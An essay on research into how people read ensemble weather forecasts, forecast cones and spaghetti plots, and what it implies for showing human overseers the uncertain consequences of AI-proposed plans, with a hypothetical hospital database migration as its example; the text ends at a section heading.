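# What research on reading ensemble weather forecasts implies for showing overseers the consequences of AI plans

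## Ensembles, spread and the overseer's problem

Some AI systems propose plans that a person must approve before they are carried out, such as a change to a company's servers or a new rota for a hospital ward. That person rarely knows what the plan will do, and has to approve or reject it based on an uncertain prediction of its effects. How should the screen show that uncertainty?

Weather services have worked on a similar question for more than thirty years. They compute many possible futures and publish them as cones on maps, bundles of storm tracks, ranges and percentages. Researchers have recorded how the public and professional forecasters read and misread these displays. Most of the evidence comes from weather, so applying it to an AI system's plan requires inference.

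### How a weather service makes an ensemble

A computer forecast needs an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, called the analysis, and a model that carries that state forward in time. Both are imperfect. The atmosphere is also chaotic, so a slight change in the starting conditions can lead to very different weather some days later. A single forecast can therefore go badly wrong with no sign beforehand that it was doubtful. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) issued single forecasts from 1979. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet*, its researchers then needed more than a decade to develop a workable alternative, and the first ensemble forecasts came out in 1992.

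An ensemble is a set of forecasts of the same situation, run from slightly different starting conditions or with different models. Each forecast, called a member, is one simulated future. ECMWF's main ensemble has 51 members. One of them, the control, uses the best available data and an unaltered model. The other 50 each differ slightly from the control. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), the forecasting system's technical manual, describes these differences in detail.

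ECMWF repeats its analysis of the present atmosphere 50 times, each time adding random noise to the observations, scaled to their estimated error. This produces 50 slightly different but plausible starting states. Experiments showed that these states alone did not reliably sample the starting uncertainty, so ECMWF also calculates which patterns of small error would grow fastest over the next 48 hours and adds random combinations of those patterns to the starting states.

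Aiming the nudges matters because it takes something like a billion numbers to describe the state of the model atmosphere, and 50 members cannot explore that many directions at random. If a randomly nudged ensemble shows close agreement, the weather may be unusually predictable that day, or the nudges may have missed the one direction in which the real error lay. A forecaster cannot tell which from the agreement alone. Aiming at the fast-growing patterns makes misleading agreement less common but does not eliminate it.

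ECMWF also varies the model itself. Thunderstorms, turbulence and many other processes happen on scales too small for a global model to calculate directly, so the model uses approximate formulas for them. ECMWF randomly varies 27 elements of these formulas, each within its own probability distribution. It then runs every member forward for 15 days, and repeats the process twelve hours later.

The ensemble produces 51 complete weather histories, and the last step is mostly counting. In an example from ECMWF's *Consideration of Probability*, a page of guidance for forecasters, 34% of the members have at least 2 mm of rain in twelve hours, so the probability of that much rain is 34%. Counting members also gives probabilities that can't be worked out from separate percentages. If the chance of rain is 40% in one period and 20% in the next, the chance of rain in at least one of them could be anything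 from 40% to 60%, depending on how many members are wet in both.

### Doubt about the present and doubt about the model

Ensemble members can disagree because forecasters don't know the exact current state of the atmosphere, or because their models of how it changes are inexact. Operational ensembles mix these two sources of uncertainty as the forecast runs. In *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting*, Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) built a machine-learning model, trained on past weather, that keeps them separate. They drew eight versions of the model with slightly different learned parameters and ran each with six different sets of alterations to the atmospheric state, renewed at every six-hour step of the forecast, for a total of 48 members.

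It helps to picture these as a grid with a row for each version of the model. Differences within a row come from doubt about the state of the atmosphere. Differences between the row averages come from doubt about the model. If every row averages the same wind speed while the members inside each row scatter widely, the doubt is all about the state; if the six members of each row agree and the rows differ, it is all about the model. The total variance is the sum of the two parts:

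$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\eta}(Y \mid \theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big[\mathbb{E}_{\eta}(Y \mid \theta)\big]$$

Here Y is the quantity of interest, such as wind speed, θ is the version of the model and η is the change to the state. The first term of the sum is the average variance within rows, and the second is the variance of the row averages.

The separation mattered for tropical cyclones. Hu and colleagues compared the two kinds of variation on 88 storms from 2023. In 69 of them, at least one forecast had a smaller track error when only the state varied than when only the model varied. For storm strength, varying only the model did better at least once in 58 storms, though the advantage was small. "At least once" is a lenient test, since the system issued several forecasts for each storm. The finding about width is probably more useful. In the forecasts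 where both tendencies appeared together, varying the model generally produced a wider scatter of tracks while varying the state produced more accurate ones, so more disagreement among members did not mean better track forecasts.

Hu and colleagues also note that their 48 members leave out other model designs, other training data, processes the model does not resolve, and conditions unlike those in its training. Such omissions are normal and differ between ensembles. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* explains that every member of ECMWF's own AI ensemble uses the same learned model, and the spread comes only from the starting conditions and random noise injected during the run. A chart of the members looks much the same whichever sources of uncertainty the ensemble includes.

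### Spread, calibration and what "20%" means

Spread is how far the members of an ensemble differ from one another. Meteorologists usually measure it as the standard deviation, the square root of

$$S^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

where the x's are the values forecast by the n members and x̄ is their average. Calibration, which meteorologists also call reliability, is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a calibrated ensemble gives a 70% chance that the temperature will pass some threshold, then the temperature passes it on 70% of the occasions when the ensemble gives that figure.

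A reader can see an ensemble's spread in a single forecast, but judging whether its percentages are calibrated requires a long record of forecasts and outcomes. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) shows formally that because the weather happens only once, nobody can work out the right probabilities from one outcome.

A made-up example shows how the two are connected. An ensemble of 50 members forecasts tomorrow's strongest gust in a coastal town. The members average 90 km/h with a spread of 12 km/h, in the usual bell-shaped distribution, and 10 of the 50 exceed 100 km/h, which the town counts as a storm. Ten out of 50 is 20%. That is a sound probability if, over the many days on which this ensemble has put the chance of a storm at 20%, a storm arrived on about one day in five. (Even then the count is rough. With a true chance of exactly 20%, luck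 in the draw of 50 members would put the number of stormy ones anywhere from 7 to 13 nearly four times in five, and outside that range the rest of the time.)

Suppose the record shows that the real gust typically misses the ensemble average by 24 km/h, twice the spread. The average is right in the long run, but the members are clustered too closely around it. The display still shows 10 stormy members out of 50, or 20%, while the real chance of a storm is about 34%.

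| Gust in the town | Share of members, in the long run | Real chance |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80 km/h | 80% | 66% |
| Over 100 km/h | 20% | 34% |
| Over 120 km/h | 0.6% | 11% |

The bottom row is the dangerous case because most ensembles of 50 drawn this way would contain no member above 120 km/h, even though the town would face such a gust about one time in nine. ECMWF warns its forecasters that raw ensemble output tends to show the pattern in the table, with low probabilities too low and high ones too high. It also advises them not to treat an event as impossible because no member forecasts it, and suggests a probability of about 1 or 2% instead. That allowance accounts only for the limited number of members and doesn't correct for a spread that is half what it should be.

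Spread can also be too wide. ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* notes that the system upgrade in May 2026 reduced the spread of near-surface winds because the ensemble had been producing excessive extremes.

Forecasting centres check for such faults by comparing spread with error. If the real outcome behaves like one more member of the ensemble, then over many forecasts

$$\text{mean squared error of the average} = \frac{n+1}{n} \times \text{mean of } S^2$$

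In the example, a spread of 12 gives an expected squared error of about 147, and the actual figure is 24², or 576, so the test would clearly reveal the fault. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because Dirkson and Buehner show that an ensemble can satisfy the equation exactly and still be unreliable. This can happen when every member varies less over a season than the real weather does. On days when the forecast is far from normal, the actual weather then repeatedly falls among the most extreme members, and those are often the days when somebody needs a warning. Their proof is theoretical and their experiments idealised, but they also found the pattern plausible in an operational forecasting system.

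In practice too, forecast ranges that are reliable on average can fail for a particular storm. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026) tested machine-learned forecasts with ranges meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time. Across all storms, the ranges contained it close to 90% of the time. For Hurricane Otis, which hit Acapulco in October 2023, they contained it 70% of the time, and the largest jumps in the storm's strength fell outside them.

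### When every member is wrong together

An ensemble with too narrow a spread understates the uncertainty, but often still shows some of it. A shared error, which all members of an ensemble make, is a harder problem because the spread cannot reveal it.

The forecasts for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica as a Category 5 storm in October 2025, contained both good and bad information about uncertainty. *Hurricane Melissa*, by Magnusson and Prates, describes the forecasts from ECMWF's two ensembles, one physics-based and one AI-based. The storm drifted west and then turned sharply north. Both ensembles tended to make the turn too early, which put the landfall too far east. But the members disagreed widely about where and when the storm would cross the coast, so anyone looking at the tracks could see that the landfall was uncertain.

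Both ensembles, however, underestimated the storm's strength. Some members of the physics-based ensemble showed it intensifying rapidly, but none took its central pressure below 900 hPa, the level observations indicated (the lower the pressure, the stronger the storm). The AI ensemble missed the intensification altogether. A reader who took the strongest member as the worst case would have prepared for a weaker storm than the one that occurred.

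Ensemble members can also share errors that come from the data. When Cyclone Mocha crossed the Bay of Bengal in May 2023, a buoy in its path began recording rising pressure while the real pressure was falling. ECMWF's quality control flagged the readings, but the system still used them to some degree. A day before landfall, the forecasts showed the storm weakening while it was strengthening. The bad readings affected both the ensemble and the main forecast. A rerun without the buoy confirmed that its data caused the error, Magnusson, Dahoui and Prates report in *Predicting tropical cyclone Mocha in the Bay of Bengal*.

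An error shared by every member of one ensemble may be absent from another, and Hurricane Otis is a debatable example. It strengthened by an estimated 90 knots (about 167 km/h) in 21 hours. Reinhart and Reinhart (2024), in *Hurricane Otis*, the official report of the US National Hurricane Center, conclude that neither the forecasters nor their models anticipated this. Emanuel and Lin (2024), in *Hurricane Otis*, agree that thirty hours before landfall no operational model had the storm reaching even marginal hurricane strength. They add that a statistical scheme gave a 25% chance of rapid intensification at that point, and that several experimental high-resolution ensembles showed a real probability of hurricane-force winds near Acapulco. The official report says the statistical aids did not indicate that rapid intensification was likely, which is also consistent with a 25% chance. Whether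 a 25% chance of catastrophe counts as a warning depends partly on the reader.

The natural remedy is to mix models that are unlikely to make the same mistakes. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) now combines 31 physics-based members with 31 AI-based ones. NOAA (2025) reports that the mixture represents uncertainty better than either half, although for hurricanes it improves forecasts of track and not of strength. Different models can still share an error. *AIFS-TC* (2026) compared several systems on Melissa, and all of them under-forecast its peak strength. With Otis, a measurement from outside the models exposed the error. Less than twelve hours before landfall, an aircraft flew into the storm and found it far stronger than any of the models had shown.

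### From members to a display

Nobody can take in 51 weather histories as they stand, so somebody has to choose what to draw. Most displays belong to one of four families:

- A boundary is a line around the area where something will probably happen, and the forecast cone, the National Hurricane Center's map of the probable track of a storm's centre, is the famous case.
- Individual tracks appear as separate lines on a spaghetti plot, often one for each member.
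- A range gives a low and a high value, such as gusts of 70 to 110 km/h.
- A percentage gives the chance of one named event.

The National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* explains that the cone's width comes from the errors in the centre's own official forecasts over the previous five years. The cone is therefore not an outline of the ensemble tracks in a spaghetti plot, though it is easy to mistake it for one. Two storms in the same ocean and season get circles of the same size, even if the models agree closely about one and disagree widely about the other. Murray (2018), in *The importance of ensemble techniques for operational space weather forecasting*, prints a spaghetti plot and a cone side by side for Hurricane Irma. A newcomer would find little in the pictures to indicate that the first shows how much the models disagree today and the second shows how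 wrong past forecasts have been.

### The overseer and the consequence display

How a forecast is displayed can matter a great deal to people making decisions. Before the 1997 flood in Grand Forks, North Dakota, the US National Weather Service gave the city an outlook with two numbers for the height of the river. People there interpreted the numbers differently, and few realised that the water could go much higher. The forecasts stayed several feet too low until a few days before the crest, and the flood did major damage. The National Research Council's *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty* (2006) cites an analysis that found the actual crest was within the expected error for such a forecast. The service could have told the city about this expected error but did not. The council thinks a fuller display may have led to better decisions, though this judgement was made in hindsight and can't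 be tested.

An overseer is a person with the authority to approve, change or stop an AI system's plan. A consequence display is whatever the overseer sees about the plan's predicted effects.

In a hypothetical hospital, an AI agent proposes to move the appointment records to a new database on Sunday night. The overseer is the head of IT, who has to approve the move. The agent has simulated the night 50 times, varying the number of damaged records it might find (doubt about the starting state) and how the new database behaves under load (doubt about the model). In 10 of the 50 runs, the booking system is still down when the clinics open at 8 a.m. on Monday. The screen might show an expected finish time of about 4 a.m., a range from 2 a.m. to 11 a.m., a 20% chance of missing the opening, or all 50 runs as separate lines. Each of these would be a consequence display based on the same runs.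 If every run assumed that the backup works, but nobody has tested it, none of the four displays would show the head of IT the most important risk, which is that the backup might fail.

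## The forecast cone and what its edge is taken to mean

The forecast cone is the picture most people see when a hurricane threatens the United States. Henson (2026) reports in *Check out the brand-new hurricane 'cone of uncertainty' graphics arriving this season* that the cone map drew more than 70% of the independent page views on the National Hurricane Center's website over five days in 2017, as Hurricane Irma approached Miami. A good deal of research suggests that many people take the cone's edge to be the limit of the danger.

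### Drawing the cone

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center mark where they expect the storm's centre to be at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead, draw a circle around each position, and join the circles to form the cone. The 72-hour circle, for example, is just large enough to hold two thirds of the Center's 72-hour forecast errors from the previous five years. The Atlantic radii for 2026 are 25 nautical miles (46 km) at 12 hours, 95 (176 km) at 72 hours and 200 (370 km) at 120 hours (National Hurricane Center, 2026).

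These numbers don't depend on the current storm. The National Hurricane Center (2026) pools five years of forecasts because its errors vary a lot from season to season. They tend to be small in years when most storms follow the trade winds at low latitudes, and larger when many forecasts concern storms in the westerlies farther north. Pooling gives a stable figure, but a storm in the westerlies then gets the same circles as a storm in the trades. Eastern Research Group's *Support for the Cone of Uncertainty Social and Behavioral Science Research Project* (2020), commissioned by the US National Weather Service, reports interviews with 12 meteorologists from six other weather services. All 12 liked the idea of a cone that would widen or narrow with the confidence in each forecast.

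The circles shrink as forecasting improves. Most of the Atlantic radii for 2026 are 4 to 8% smaller than those for 2025, so a town just inside last year's cone could fall outside this year's even if the forecast were identical. The circles are still sized so that the storm's centre should fall outside any given one about one time in three.

### What the edge separates

Suppose two towns lie 90 and 100 nautical miles from the storm's forecast position 72 hours ahead. The 2026 circle has a radius of 95 nautical miles, so the first town is inside it and the second is outside. How different are their chances of having the storm's centre overhead at that hour?

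A rough answer needs an assumption about the errors. If they scatter equally in all directions in the usual bell-shaped (Gaussian) way, with standard deviation σ along each direction, then the share of errors smaller than a distance r is

$$P(R \le r) = 1 - e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Two thirds of the errors fall within 95 nautical miles, which makes σ about 64. The density, meaning the chance per square mile that the centre is at a particular spot, falls with distance in proportion to the exponential term. Comparing the two towns gives

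$$\frac{\text{density at } 100}{\text{density at } 90} = e^{-(100^2 - 90^2)/(2 \times 64^2)} \approx 0.79$$

The town outside the cone has a chance about 21% lower than the town inside it. Ten miles make nearly as much difference well within the cone, where the density drops by about 15% between 60 and 70 nautical miles. The chance falls smoothly with distance, and the cone's edge marks a convenient point in that decline.

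Someone who treats a town just inside the forecast cone as at risk and one just outside it as safe is showing the containment effect, the tendency to read a drawn boundary as the line between danger and safety. The cone also covers only the likely path of the storm's centre. Damaging winds and floods can extend a hundred miles or more from the centre, so both towns may need to prepare wherever it goes.

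### One moment and the whole path

The two-thirds figure applies to each circle separately. A resident may want to know whether the storm will stay inside the cone for all five days, and a high chance at each moment doesn't guarantee a high chance throughout. If a forecast had ten circles, each with a 90% chance of containing the storm, and the errors were independent, the chance of the storm staying inside throughout would be 0.9^10, or about 35%.

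Track errors at different forecast times are far from independent. A storm that is well to the left of its forecast position after 48 hours will probably still be to the left after 60. If the errors were independent and each of the eight circles had a two-thirds chance of containing the storm, all eight would contain it in only 4% of forecasts. When the National Hurricane Center (2024) examined past tracks, the entire five-day path stayed within the cone roughly 60 to 70% of the time. Most timing errors don't count as misses in that figure, because a storm that moves slowly along the expected route stays in the cone even when it is far enough behind schedule to be outside the circle for that hour.

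The figure for the whole path happens to be close to the figure for a single forecast time, but there's no reason to expect this of every cone. The two figures are easy to confuse, and the National Hurricane Center's current definition page no longer includes the one for the whole path. A Miami Herald caption (2026) said a new experimental version of the cone had "a 90% chance of containing the storm's path", whereas the Center's 90% refers to each forecast time. The caption may turn out to be roughly right, but only a count of whole tracks could establish that.

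### How people misread it

The first big case was Florida's 2004 hurricane season, when four hurricanes struck the state in two months, only two years after the cone's debut. The official graphic then showed the forecast track as a thin black line down the middle of the cone. For about 30 hours, the line in successive forecasts for Hurricane Charley ran to Tampa Bay. Then, less than two hours before landfall, a new forecast moved the line about 100 miles south. Charley hit Punta Gorda, in Charlotte County, with winds of 145 mph (233 km/h). Many residents had stayed at home, although the county had been in the cone for four days.

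*Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007) examined how people had understood the forecast cone, using interviews with television forecasters, 101 newspaper articles, 962 public comments and a government survey of residents. In the survey, 53% of people in the most exposed zones around Tampa Bay had evacuated, compared with 31% in similar zones on the southwest coast, where Hurricane Charley came ashore. About half of those who stayed on the southwest coast said they would have left if the storm had appeared to be heading directly for them.

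People seem to have read the line and ignored the cone around it. Broad and colleagues don't claim that the graphic caused the difference, since evacuation also depends on official orders, housing, transport and past experience. The survey also didn't record whose version of the cone people had seen, and many television stations drew their own. Still, the episode shows that people inside the cone may not feel warned when the line runs somewhere else. The Center took the line off its default map in 2009, though viewers can switch it back on.

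A 2016 study by Ruginski and colleagues, which also appeared as a conference abstract, *Understanding the Cone of Uncertainty*, varied only how the forecast was drawn. Each participant saw one of five displays and estimated the damage at a marked location. The displays were a cone with a central line, a cone without it, a cone whose colour faded as the probability fell, a single track, and an ensemble of many tracks. With any of the three cones, people expected places on the storm's central path to suffer more damage at a later time than at an earlier one. With the ensemble display, they expected less damage at the later time.

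One possible explanation is that people saw the widening cone as a growing storm. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) tested this in the first of three experiments in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*. They showed 179 students in Utah a forecast of a hurricane in the Gulf of Mexico, either as a cone or as an ensemble of tracks, with an oil rig marked on the map. The students were told the storm's starting size or wind speed and chose, on a nine-step scale, what it would be if the storm reached the rig. Neither display contained information about changes in size or wind speed, so the best answer was no change.

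At the centre of the forecast, students who saw the cone raised their answers by more than those who saw the tracks, by about 0.7 of a step for size and 0.85 for wind speed. Afterwards, 70% of the cone viewers agreed that the display showed the hurricane getting larger over time, against 39% of the track viewers. Only 39% of the cone viewers agreed that it showed forecasters becoming less certain about the path, which is what the widening means, against 53% of the track viewers. This last difference only just reached statistical significance.

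Only 3% of these students had been through a hurricane, but *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the "Cone of Uncertainty" Graphic* (Evans, Broad and colleagues, 2022) found that many people who see the cone every summer also misread it. Its online survey showed an official cone graphic to 2,847 Florida residents. Of these, 48% thought the cone showed all possible paths of the storm's centre, and 48% thought it meant that areas outside were not predicted to be damaged. On the full graphic, 44% thought they could find the size of the storm, which it doesn't show.

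The survey is better evidence that the graphic leaves many people without the right answer than that half of Floridians firmly believe storms stay inside the cone. Only 18% got all four questions about the cone right, compared with about 6% expected from guessing. These were true-or-false questions, so guessing would produce about 50% wrong answers on each. Some respondents may also have been careless or confused by the answer scales, since 29% said they would be least worried by a hurricane warning, the most serious alert on the map.

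More education did not help respondents read the graphic. If anything, people with higher degrees did slightly worse on the full graphic and on the dotted part of the cone, which then marked days four and five, while older and richer respondents did better. Evans and colleagues had not expected the result on education, and their sample was younger and more educated than the state as a whole. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that only poorly educated readers misread the cone.

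### Hurricane Ian

In September 2022, much of what happened with Charley happened again with Hurricane Ian on the same stretch of coast. Henson writes that the official track pointed to the Tampa Bay area less than 36 hours before Ian came ashore near Fort Myers, well to the south. *Hurricane Ian* (Bucci, Alaka and colleagues, 2023), the official report on the storm, estimates the winds at the first landfall there at 130 knots (241 km/h). The sea rose 10 to 15 feet (3 to 4.6 m) above ground level at Fort Myers Beach. Ian was responsible for more than 150 deaths and over $112 billion in damage.

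Part of the difficulty was that Ian was moving almost parallel to Florida's west coast. The National Hurricane Center (2022) warned the day before landfall that this made it hard to pinpoint the worst-hit area. If a storm approaches a straight coast at 20 degrees, a sideways error of 20 miles moves the landfall by nearly 60 miles. A forecast that is quite accurate by the Center's usual measure can therefore predict landfall at the wrong city.

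Hurricane Ian's centre veered towards the right-hand edge of the cone, but the storm surge caused major flooding as far south as Naples, well outside it. The cone is meant to show where the centre might go, and it was reasonably accurate about that, but anyone in Naples who took its edge for the limit of the danger was badly wrong.

Other forecasts at the time made the danger outside the cone easier to see. Two days before landfall, the National Hurricane Center (2022) gave Naples an 85% chance of sustained tropical-storm-force winds, almost as high as Tampa's 90%. The next day's briefing also included an explicit warning that impacts could occur well outside the cone. Henson treats Ian as a painful lesson about the containment effect. The flooding shows that the effect can be dangerous, but the death toll can't show how many people stayed because they had misread a map.

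### Explanations and redesigns

Explaining what the cone means may improve people's answers to a quiz without changing their decisions. A person may be able to repeat that the cone doesn't show the storm's size and still judge the danger to a town as if it did. Boone, Gunalp and Hegarty studied the influence of such explanations in a 2018 paper called *Explicit versus actionable knowledge*, a title that points to this difficulty.

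People also have to read the explanation. In *Exploring the Impact of Visualization Design on Non-Expert Interpretation of Hurricane Forecast Path*, Millet, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) tracked the eye movements of 43 university students as they worked with the official cone and two redesigns. The first redesign blurred the cone's hard edge and gave a longer explanation of how to read the cone. The second used three shades of grey for the areas with a 33%, 50% and 67% chance of containing the storm's centre, and moved the official storm alerts to a separate map. Students spent the least time on the second redesign's instructions, which were the longest of the three and were placed halfway down the page.

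For each of nine storms, the students divided 100 points among eight compass directions to show where they thought the centre would go. The researchers compared their answers with those of three experienced hurricane forecasters. With the official cone, students placed about 21 of the 100 points differently from the forecasters. With the blurred cone, they placed about 23 differently, a small but statistically significant increase in disagreement. The result for the shaded cone fell between the two.

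The interviews were more discouraging. Some students thought a fuzzy edge made the warning less urgent. The official cone was the most popular of the three, with 19 first-place votes, but all five of those 19 students who explained what it meant got it wrong. A few others said the shaded version removed a false sense of security. The main task was about the storm's direction, not safety just outside the edge, so it didn't directly measure whether blurring weakens the containment effect. Millet and colleagues still conclude that small changes to the cone are not enough, and recommend designing displays around the hazards instead of the path of the storm's centre. Ruginski's experiment supports that conclusion, since people who saw its fading cone still tended to think the storm was growing.

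Adding information has had mixed results. In *Developing Experimental Probabilistic Intensity Forecast Products for Landfalling Tropical Cyclones*, Eicher, Halperin and colleagues (2025) showed 1,058 Floridians either the usual cone or one of four prototypes that added the chance of landfall in each region and the strongest storm to prepare for there. People rated the cone as easier to understand than three of the four prototypes, and most other differences were slight. After the researchers revised the prototypes, people understood some aspects of the storm's strength better. The new graphics were meant to supplement the cone, so the study doesn't settle what to do about the cone itself.

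### The experimental cone of 2026

The Center has made small changes to the cone and is testing a bigger one. The standard graphic for 2026 shows storm alerts inland as well as on the coast. It also uses the same shading for all five days, which removes the dotted section that 58% of the Floridians in the 2019 survey mistook for the storm at its largest.

Alongside the standard cone, the Center has issued an experimental cone meant to contain the storm's centre 90% of the time at each forecast hour. The simplest way to reach 90% would be to enlarge the circles. With Gaussian errors, a 90% circle has a radius 45% greater than a two-thirds circle, so the 72-hour radius would grow from 95 to about 138 nautical miles and the circle's area would more than double.

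The experimental cone avoids much of that growth by using ellipses instead of circles. A storm can be off to one side of its forecast track (a cross-track error) or run ahead of or behind schedule (an along-track error). Along-track errors tend to be larger, especially four or five days out. A circle large enough to cover them is wider than it needs to be across the track, while an ellipse can stretch along the track and stay narrow. Robbie Berg, who coordinates warnings at the Center, told Henson that going to 90% mostly makes the cone longer and not much wider.

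Whether the ellipses really hold 90% depends on how the Center sets their axes. The National Hurricane Center (2026) bases them on the 90th percentile of the along-track and cross-track errors, and adds that the centre should remain within each ellipse 90% of the time. Taken literally, the first statement doesn't lead to the second. If each axis simply reaches the 90th percentile of its own kind of error, a storm has a 90% chance of an acceptable timing error and a 90% chance of an acceptable sideways error. The chance of both is 81% if the two are independent, and the ellipse also cuts off the corners where both errors are fairly large. For Gaussian errors, an ellipse that extends k standard deviations along each axis contains

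$$P = 1 - e^{-k^2/2}$$

The 90th percentile of a single error is k = 1.645, which holds only about 74%. Holding 90% requires a k of about 2.15, which makes both axes 30% longer.

The Center doesn't mention any such lengthening in its public descriptions, though its summary of the season's changes puts "90th percentile" in quotation marks, perhaps because the phrase is a simplification. If timing errors are typically 50% larger than sideways ones, setting the axes separately would make the cone about 12% narrower than the present one, while scaling them to hold 90% of storm positions would make it about 15% wider. Berg described a slight widening, which fits the second method better. This is an inference from a rough model, and counting how many of the past five years' storm positions fell inside the ellipses would settle it.

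If the 90% figure is right, the storm's centre will be outside the ellipse for a given hour about one time in ten, instead of one time in three. People who think the centre never leaves the cone will be wrong less often. But the new shape still widens with time, which the Utah students took to mean that the storm was growing, and it still covers only the storm's centre. Surge like Ian's could reach well beyond it. The National Weather Service's *Soliciting Comments on the Experimental Tropical Cyclone Track and Error Cone Graphics* (2026) invited comments until 30 November 2026. Comments can show what people like, but the students preferred the old cone and then misexplained it, which is a reason to test comprehension separately.

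### The case for keeping the cone

One reason to keep the cone despite these problems is that people may be using it for something simpler than the researchers' questions assume. Gina Eosco, who directs NOAA's Weather Program Office and has long studied how people interpret the cone, told Henson that the public sees it as an area of concern and a sign to keep following the forecast. For that purpose, it doesn't matter much whether the edge stands for 67% or 90%. The meteorologists interviewed by Eastern Research Group likewise valued the cone as a familiar signal that a storm has formed and could become a threat.

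The same project's review of 56 studies and government reports suggests that the cone may have only a modest effect on what people do. It can raise concern without leading people to evacuate, and in some cases it has lowered their sense of personal risk. If the cone mostly prompts people to look for more information, misreading its edge does less harm, provided they then find the surge and wind forecasts. People just outside the edge are still a worry, because they may never start looking.

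A much wider cone would reach people outside the current one, but more people would find themselves inside it year after year with nothing happening, and they might learn to ignore it. Evacuation decisions depend largely on the risk of storm surge, for which the Center issues separate warnings, so widening the cone would create more false alarms to reach people whom those warnings already cover. The two-thirds cone was a compromise between leaving out people who are hit and including too many who are not. The ellipses are an attempt at a better compromise, since they include more of the storm's likely positions while adding much less coastline than a wider cone would.

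Removing features from a forecast map can also have drawbacks. The track line seems to have misled people during Charley, but it may also encourage people to prepare. In an experiment by Meyer and colleagues, described in the Eastern Research Group review, participants sat in a simulated living room and followed the news as a hurricane approached. Those whose maps included the track line prepared more than those who saw only the cone, even when they lived far from the predicted path.

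## Individual tracks: spaghetti plots and their alternatives

Forecasters can draw a storm's possible paths instead of a boundary. A spaghetti plot has no edge that people could mistake for the limit of the danger, and the Utah students who saw one were less likely to think the storm was growing. But people tend to give too much weight to a line that crosses the place they care about. Some spaghetti plots also draw good and poor forecasts the same way.

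### Two charts that look the same

News outlets often call these charts "spaghetti models", as in the headline of ABC News' *Spaghetti models, rapid intensification, storm surge. Confused?* (2026). On some charts each line comes from a different model, as the name suggests, but on others all the lines are members of a single ensemble.

Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, shows forecast tracks for two Pacific storms from an experimental 64-member Google DeepMind ensemble. Forecasters usually treat the members of such an ensemble as about equally likely, so the share of a storm's tracks that pass near a port is the ensemble's probability that the storm will. The small gaps between neighbouring tracks mean nothing, because another run with different random changes would put tracks in some of them.

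On a chart of different models, the density of lines depends heavily on which models the chart's maker included. Lowry reports that DeepMind's model had smaller average track errors in 2026, up to early September, than any other publicly available model. A chart with one line per model would still give it only one line, the same as the worst model. Some public charts have included a line that extends the storm's current motion, which forecasters use as a baseline for judging real forecasts.

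The probability that the storm passes near a place is roughly the total weight of the tracks that do so:

$$P(\text{near}) \approx \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{near}} w_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

For an ensemble of n equally likely members, every weight is 1/n, so counting lines is enough to estimate how likely an outcome is. For a mixture of models, the weights should differ, and the chart rarely gives them. Suppose six of ten lines reach Florida and four turn out to sea. If three of the six come from versions of the same model, they may count for little more than one line, which makes the balance about four against four. If the two most accurate models produced lines that turn out to sea, Florida is probably not the likelier outcome.

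### What the lines preserve

As Hurricane Irma approached Florida in 2017, many of the possible tracks ran up either the west or the east coast. Witt and Clegg (2021) point out in *Dynamic Ensemble Visualizations to Support Understanding for Uncertain Trajectories* that the forecast cone covered the whole peninsula and did not show that these two routes were more likely than the others. Plotting the tracks individually would have shown the two clusters.

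A simplified version of Irma shows how much a boundary can hide. Suppose half the tracks follow each coast, the two clusters are 200 km apart, and the tracks in each scatter around its centre with a standard deviation of 50 km. The average track runs up the middle of the state. The chance of the storm's centre passing over a town there, compared with a town on either coast, is

$$\frac{\text{density in the middle}}{\text{density on a coast}} \approx \frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{-100^2/(2 \times 50^2)}}{\tfrac{1}{2}} \approx 0.27$$

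So the town in the middle is about a quarter as likely to be hit, but anyone who assumes that danger is greatest along a cone's centre line would think it was the most exposed of the three.

A line also shows the order of events. Hurricane Jeanne made a loop in 2004, as forecasters expected, but Witt and Clegg note that the loop turned the forecast cone into something like a circle, which didn't show where the storm would go next. A single track would have shown the loop. Separate tracks also keep outliers, such as the one ensemble member in 50 in which the storm turns towards a city that it misses in the other 49.

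Some evidence suggests that people notice these patterns. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Hurricane Forecasts with Animated Risk Trajectories* (Witt, Labe and colleagues, 2023), participants watched icons that each moved along one possible path. Their judgements of risk depended on how densely the icons were packed and on whether the paths formed one cluster or two.

### The collocation effect

The main known bias with spaghetti plots is the collocation effect, in which people judge a place to be at greater risk because a drawn track happens to pass through it. Padilla and colleagues found it in the second and third experiments of their study comparing cones with tracks.

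In the second experiment, 43 students looked at maps of hurricane tracks over the Gulf of Mexico, each showing two oil rigs about 100 km apart. On every map, a track ran through one rig and missed the other. The students had to say which rig would suffer more damage. The right answer was always the rig nearer the centre of the forecast, where the tracks were densest.

According to the researchers' statistical model, the students chose the nearer rig over 99% of the time when the track ran through it, but only 64% of the time when the track ran through the farther rig. In the third experiment, 35 students could also answer that the damage would be equal. Among the answers that picked a rig, the nearer one's share fell from over 99% to 55%.

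The model's estimates allow for differences between individual students, so they can differ from the raw counts, in which the effect looks larger. When a single track ran through the farther rig, students in the second experiment wrongly chose that rig in 304 of 688 trials, or 44%. In the third experiment, that wrong answer was the most common one. Students gave it in 238 of 560 trials, chose the nearer rig in 182 and called it a tie in 140.

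It is a mistake because each line is only one sample of where the storm might go. A hurricane is also far wider than a line on a map, so a storm whose center passes 20 km from a rig threatens it almost as much as one whose center passes directly over it. Someone who knew only what a few tracks showed could reasonably take a track through a place as some evidence that storms can go there. But the overall pattern of the tracks is much better evidence, and these students could see it.

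### More tracks, or better instructions

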